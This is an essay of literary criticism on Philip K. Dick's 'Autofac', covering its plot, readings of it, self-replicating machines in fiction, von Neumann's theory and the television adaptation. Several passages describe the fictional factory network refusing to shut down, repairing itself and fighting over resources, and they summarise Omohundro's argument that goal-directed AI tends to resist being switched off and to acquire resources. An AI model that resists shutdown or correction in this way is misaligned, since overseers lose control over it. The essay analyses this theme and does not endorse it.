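Both the dates and the plots count against some readers' suggestion that the American publisher EC Comics based its story "The People's Choice!" on "Nanny". CGC Comics' *Weird Science #16* dates the issue containing the EC story to November–December 1952, more than two years before *Startling Stories* printed "Nanny". The plots are also completely different. bare bones e-zine's *EC Comics! It's An Entertaining Comic Issue 29* (2017) describes the EC story as one in which American voters elect a television hand puppet as president, and the puppet turns out to be an alien parasite living on the puppeteer's arm.

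The confusion probably comes from the last episode of *Perversions of Science*, a 1997 HBO series. B&S About Movies' *Perversions of Science E10* (2025) notes that the episode took its title from the comic, which has a different story. The episode's plot is very close to Dick's. According to Paralysis Shriek's review (2016), a father finds that his family's robot, Nana, goes out at night to fight other robots in the street. After they destroy her, a repairman admits that the manufacturer uses the fights to make people upgrade. The scriptwriter may well have known "Nanny", though the credits name only the comics as a source.

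In the episode, a single company, Ultrabot, has planned the whole thing. The father then buys a patriotic new model called Liberty 1, and a miniature alien turns out to be driving it.

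## "Autofac": factories that cannot be told to stop

Unlike the firms in "Nanny", which need customers, the factories in "Autofac" give their goods away, and nobody can refuse a delivery. An autofac is an automatic factory that finds its materials, makes and delivers goods, and repairs itself without people. Early in a nuclear war called the Total Global Conflict, a worldwide network of autofacs under the Institute of Applied Cybernetics began supplying the population. Five years later the war is over and the Institute has vanished, but the autofacs still send out trucks of goods. The survivors would like to run industry themselves before the minerals run out.

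*Galaxy* printed the story in November 1955, thirteen months after Dick's agent received it. In *Design World*, Andrew Wheeler quotes the magazine's teaser, which is about how man can stand on his own feet "when his own machines cut the ground out from under him". The image is almost literal for Judith O'Neill, a character who feels that if she stamped hard enough, she would fall into a factory tunnel.

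### Smashed goods and pizzled milk

The story, which Fandom's *Autofac* reprints in full, opens with three men waiting beside a road near Kansas City. Perine and Morrison live there, while O'Neill comes from the Chicago region and is the closest thing to an expert anyone has left. He has brought a clipboard so they can keep track of what doesn't work.

A truck with no driver's cabin arrives and tips out its cartons. The men smash everything in them, including a microscope, a radio and a lot of food. The truck radios the factory and tips out an identical load. The men try to put the second load back on the truck, but it dumps the cartons back on the road faster than they can lift them.

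Next they drink some of the milk, spit it out and curse. This finally gets them a printed form with boxes for every ordinary defect. O'Neill thinks that if they tick one, the factory will test the milk, find nothing wrong and ignore them. So Morrison writes in the space for further remarks that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word is nonsense, so the factory has no test for it and has to send a representative to ask what it means.

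The representative is an upright machine that speaks in the recorded voice of a long-dead technician. It warns that it is "not capable of conceptual thought". O'Neill tells it that a product is "pizzled" when nobody needs it, which turns a complaint about milk into a complaint about the factory. The machine replies that the area does need milk, that there is no other source, and that its original instructions list milk as essential to the human diet. O'Neill says they would rather go without. When that fails too, he stops pretending and tells the machine that the war is over and people want to take charge of the equipment.

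The machine answers that the network will shut down only when its production "merely duplicates outside production". Its samples show no outside production, so the network will continue. Morrison hits the machine with a steel pipe, and the others in the room join in. A repair team rolls through the door, collects the pieces and leaves, and an exact duplicate of the representative walks in.

### The shut-off rule

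The network's makers planned for it to stop once people could feed and clothe themselves and no longer needed it. This rule made some sense in wartime, because a factory that closed on anyone's order could leave a town to starve, and the order might come from the enemy.

The rule fails because the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk, and there are no cows. People need machines to start production, but they can't get them until production has started. "We'll never have a chance!" Perine shouts after the representative.

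He may be slightly too gloomy. When the deliveries stop later in the story, the settlements grow wheat, make coarse clothes and hammer out tools by hand, and they could presumably have begun some of this sooner. But few people would make rough trousers while a truck was bringing better ones free, and a few wheat fields would hardly duplicate the output of a factory that also makes radios and medicines.

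The other way to stop the network was an order from the Institute, which once had complete control of it, but the war wiped out the knowledge of how to send one. O'Neill guesses that half a dozen signals out of a billion might work. The settlers can still order goods from the factory and report items that arrive sour or cracked. These messages all help the factory supply people better, and the form gives the settlers no way to say that they want nothing.

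Attacking the equipment does not help either, because the network responds to damage by repairing it, which is the feedback that Wiener described. The factory registers a smashed carton or a smashed representative as a shortage and replaces it. O'Neill once shorted out the fence around the Chicago factory long enough to steal some data tapes, and the factory built a better fence. While his neighbours are still beating the representative, he tells Judith that they are only teaching the network to defend itself.

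### The war over tungsten

The second representative protests that breaking equipment wastes raw materials, which are running dangerously low. This gives O'Neill his best idea, which is that two factories might fight over a scarce material they both badly need. Each factory has its own territory, and its machines normally ignore those of its neighbours. From a helicopter, O'Neill and Morrison watch one factory's search party drive straight past another's ore carts.

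The settlers use the ordering system to find a material the factories lack. They collect their slips for out-of-stock goods and work backwards from the missing products to the missing ingredient. This is risky because a complicated product has many ingredients. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories turn out to be short of tungsten, so the settlers strip it from cutting tools, electrical switches and surgical instruments and pile it at an equal distance from both.

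Pittsburgh's machines reach the heap first and cart off most of it before one of Detroit's rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements, then guns, and start lining up allies. A car delivers a message to the Kansas City settlement that all shipments are suspended until further notice. Each factory must secure its materials and apparently has no instruction to share them. O'Neill has succeeded where the steel pipe failed by using the factories' own instructions against them.

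Thirteen months later the settlers have horse-drawn carts and a telegraph, and their neat houses are falling apart. They watch a flying bomb from San Francisco circle over the Kansas City factory. When the doors open for a battered ore cart carrying a few scraps, the bomb follows it inside. O'Neill had hoped to take over the machinery, but the explosions have melted it into lumps. Looking back at the shabby settlement, he wonders whether this was what they wanted.

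The representative was right that people needed the milk. O'Neill had earlier pitied the people trying to rebuild a ruined town without the network's help, and his own settlement was now closer to their condition. But O'Neill was also right that the network could not go on, since it had already used up half a dozen basic minerals. The settlers had to choose between comfort that would run out and immediate poverty, and it is hard to blame them for hoping for something better.

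Deep in the wreck, O'Neill and Morrison feel the floor vibrating. They cut through it with a blowtorch and glimpse an assembly line in a sealed chamber. The line stops, a machine welds a patch over the hole, and the line starts again. A quarter of a mile away they find a nozzle in the rock firing metal pellets into the sky at constantly changing angles. One pellet has split open, and machines smaller than ants are working inside it. Another pellet has already begun to build a miniature copy of the factory.

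"We're back where we started from," O'Neill says. If the seeds carry the old instructions, as seems likely, the new factories will eventually deliver milk and continue until somebody else produces it.

### Survival or ecology?

The science fiction writer Thomas Disch put "Autofac" in *The Ruins of Earth*, his 1971 anthology of stories about environmental disaster, and called it one of the genre's earliest warnings about ecology. Dick replied in a 1976 note that he had been thinking instead that fully automated factories "might begin to show the instinct for survival which organic living entities have", and might find similar solutions.

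Disch had good grounds for his reading. The network's search parties hunt for the last scraps of ore, and when materials run low, it reserves what remains for consumer goods. Americans were already worrying about shortages in the early 1950s. In 1952 a presidential commission under William Paley, the head of the broadcaster CBS, reported on the country's growing demand for raw materials. The story is weaker as a warning about damage to nature, because hydrogen bombs rather than factories made the craters and the mutant rats.

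Dick's account fits the ending better. The factory scatters seeds as a plant does, but only when it is close to destruction. The word "instinct" is still doubtful for the first half of the story, where every repair serves the deliveries. It is less doubtful during the tungsten war, when the factories use scarce minerals for more than a year to protect a supply service that no longer supplies anyone. Deliveries may resume, as "until further notice" suggests, but by then survival has replaced the deliveries it was supposed to support.

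Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, later argued that a machine could behave this way without any instinct. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he reasoned that a system with a goal prefers actions that advance it. Almost any goal therefore gives the system a reason to protect itself, because it can't pursue the goal once it is destroyed or switched off. A chess-playing robot, to use his example, can win no more games once it is off. The system also has a reason to acquire materials and energy, since having more of them usually helps. Omohundro thought designers could counteract these tendencies, but only if they took care to.

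The autofacs fit Omohundro's argument well, even in their fight over tungsten, but the argument appeared 53 years after the story. "Autofac" is not evidence that Omohundro was right, because Dick decided what the factories would do. Omohundro was also describing systems that can work out what would happen if they were destroyed, whereas the factories' representative says it cannot think in concepts.

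Dick leaves open whether the engineers expected bombs and built in the repair crews and the seeds, or the factories developed them on their own. O'Neill takes the first view of the hidden chamber when he calls it "set to continue after the rest is gone". But a few minutes earlier, he said that the factories had started dividing themselves into separate sections during the fighting, which sounds more like their own doing.

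### Was it among the first?

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials around it. In their technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle call "Autofac" "perhaps one of the first" descriptions of such a machine in science fiction. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) makes the same claim without the "perhaps".

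Dick had written on the subject before "Autofac". In "The Gun" (1952), space travellers land on a dead planet and disable an enormous automatic gun that has shot down their ship. After they leave, small machines come out and begin to repair it. That story has self-repair but no copying. "Second Variety", published in May 1953, goes much further. Unsupervised underground factories make killing machines called claws, and then new models that nobody ordered, disguised as a wounded soldier, a small boy with a teddy bear and a young woman. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, consider it the most explicit treatment of machine reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. Its factories make better and better weapons, while the seeds in "Autofac" make more factories.

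Other writers had written about self-replicating machines long before Dick. Taylor and Dorin describe many of these writers in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, and *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) adds several that the book missed.

| Work | Date | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* | 1872 | Machines reproduce collectively, with different machines doing different parts of the work, as in an ant colony. |
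| Frigyes Karinthy, *Voyage to Faremido* | 1916 | Musical machines on another planet assemble new ones in a vast factory. |
| S. Fowler Wright, "Automata" | 1929 | Machines design their own offspring and replace humanity. |
| Maurice Hugi, "The Mechanical Mice" | 1941 | A "Robot Mother" sends out small workers to gather the materials it needs to reproduce. |
| A. E. van Vogt, "M 33 in Andromeda" | 1943 | Human explorers build a self-reproducing machine that manufactures torpedoes. |

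"The Mechanical Mice" already has the search parties, and van Vogt's machine already makes a product as well as copies of itself, so "Autofac" is early only in a loose sense. But Dick seems unusual in giving the power to reproduce to a factory that makes razor blades and milk.

### Von Neumann's theory

By 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself. Such a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Taylor and Dorin explain that he avoided this problem with a machine that has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape of instructions.

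1. The building unit reads the tape and builds whatever machine it describes.
2. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. The control unit makes the other two work together, so that the new machine gets the new tape.

If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a second machine with its own tape, which can then do the same. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it. Chance copying errors can pass to the offspring, which allows such machines to evolve.

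Freitas and Merkle think Dick had probably read this work, since he wrote about von Neumann's game theory. That is a weak reason, because game theory was far better known. Dick could have found von Neumann's lecture in a 1951 volume on the brain, but the first popular account, Kemeny's *Man Viewed as a Machine*, appeared in *Scientific American* in April 1955, after Dick's agent had received "Autofac" in October 1954.

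The story shows little sign of the theory. *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, a student essay (Srinivasan, 2001), checks the autofacs against five of von Neumann's requirements and finds that they meet all of them, including evolution, on the grounds that the seeds build improved factories. But O'Neill sees only a small replica, with no improvements. Dick also never explains how a pellet contains the plan of a factory, the problem von Neumann solved. The Institute's name suggests that Dick knew about cybernetics, but he may have based the ending only on the way a dandelion spreads its seeds.

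The year after "Autofac" appeared, the mathematician Edward Moore seriously proposed something similar. As Freitas and Merkle recount, Moore imagined "artificial living plants" that would sit on the seashore, extract magnesium and other materials from their surroundings, and build copies of themselves for people to harvest. He pointed out that an ordinary automatic factory produces at a constant rate, but these plants would multiply. If each made one copy a year, a single plant would become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, in thirty years. Moore saw that somebody would have to stop them before they filled the oceans and continents, and suggested designing them to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them.

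### The quarrel with Gold

"Autofac" seems to have been the story that ended Dick's dealings with H. L. Gold for several years. Dick objected to Gold's rewriting, as did other authors. William Tenn complained of finding a paragraph of Gold's private musings in the middle of one of Tenn's stories. Dick recalled telling Gold that he would sell him nothing more unless the changes stopped, "after which he bought nothing from me at all". In 1973 he described the break as his own refusal to sell. Either way, it was expensive for Dick, because *Galaxy* was his main source of income.

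A letter from Dick's agent in January 1956 confirms the break, and *Galaxy* did not publish Dick again until "War Game" in 1959. The quarrel is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one sentence of the magazine text. For example, at the end O'Neill reflects that it "would be neat" if some of the seeds escaped the Earth's gravity and spread autofacs through the universe, as he thinks they might. The remark is odd after all he has been through, and either Dick or Gold could have written it.

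### Later readings and the television version

Recent scholars have mostly been interested in how modern the network looks. Mark Paterson, in *Consumption and Everyday Life* (2023), finds its vast warehouses and automated deliveries "eerily recognizable". The philosopher Colin Koopman instead reads the story as a product of the 1950s. In *How We Became Our Data* (2019), a history of how information came to define people, he says that it "poignantly captured the concern of its moment". The complaint form suits his subject, since the factory can deal with the settlers only as entries on a sheet.

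Jordan Belor cites the story in "Merging AI technology with the corporate form" (2024), a chapter in a book on law and science fiction. Like an autofac, a company can outlive its founders and keep pursuing the purpose they gave it. But shareholders can vote to wind up a company and a court can dissolve it, whereas the autofacs' only equivalent of shareholders or a court was the Institute.

Travis Beacham adapted "Autofac" for the television series *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, which began in 2017. Bárbara Rocha and Ubirajara Cunha compare the two versions in "Natureza Programada" ("Programmed Nature", 2025). Beacham keeps the unwanted deliveries and the complaint that brings a representative, now a humanlike robot named Alice. The settlers capture her and use her to get into the factory, where Emily, who leads the raid, learns that the war killed everybody. Emily and her neighbours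 are robots with human memories, which the factory built because it had no customers left.

Beacham's version reverses Dick's premise. Dick's factories keep producing goods for people who say they don't want them, while Beacham's factory produces people so that somebody will want its goods. Beacham's ending is also much more hopeful. Emily, a copy of a woman who helped design the factory, has hidden a computer virus in her own mind, and it shuts the factory down when the factory examines her. In Dick's story, O'Neill has no such chance, because everybody who knew how to give the shutdown order died without passing it on.
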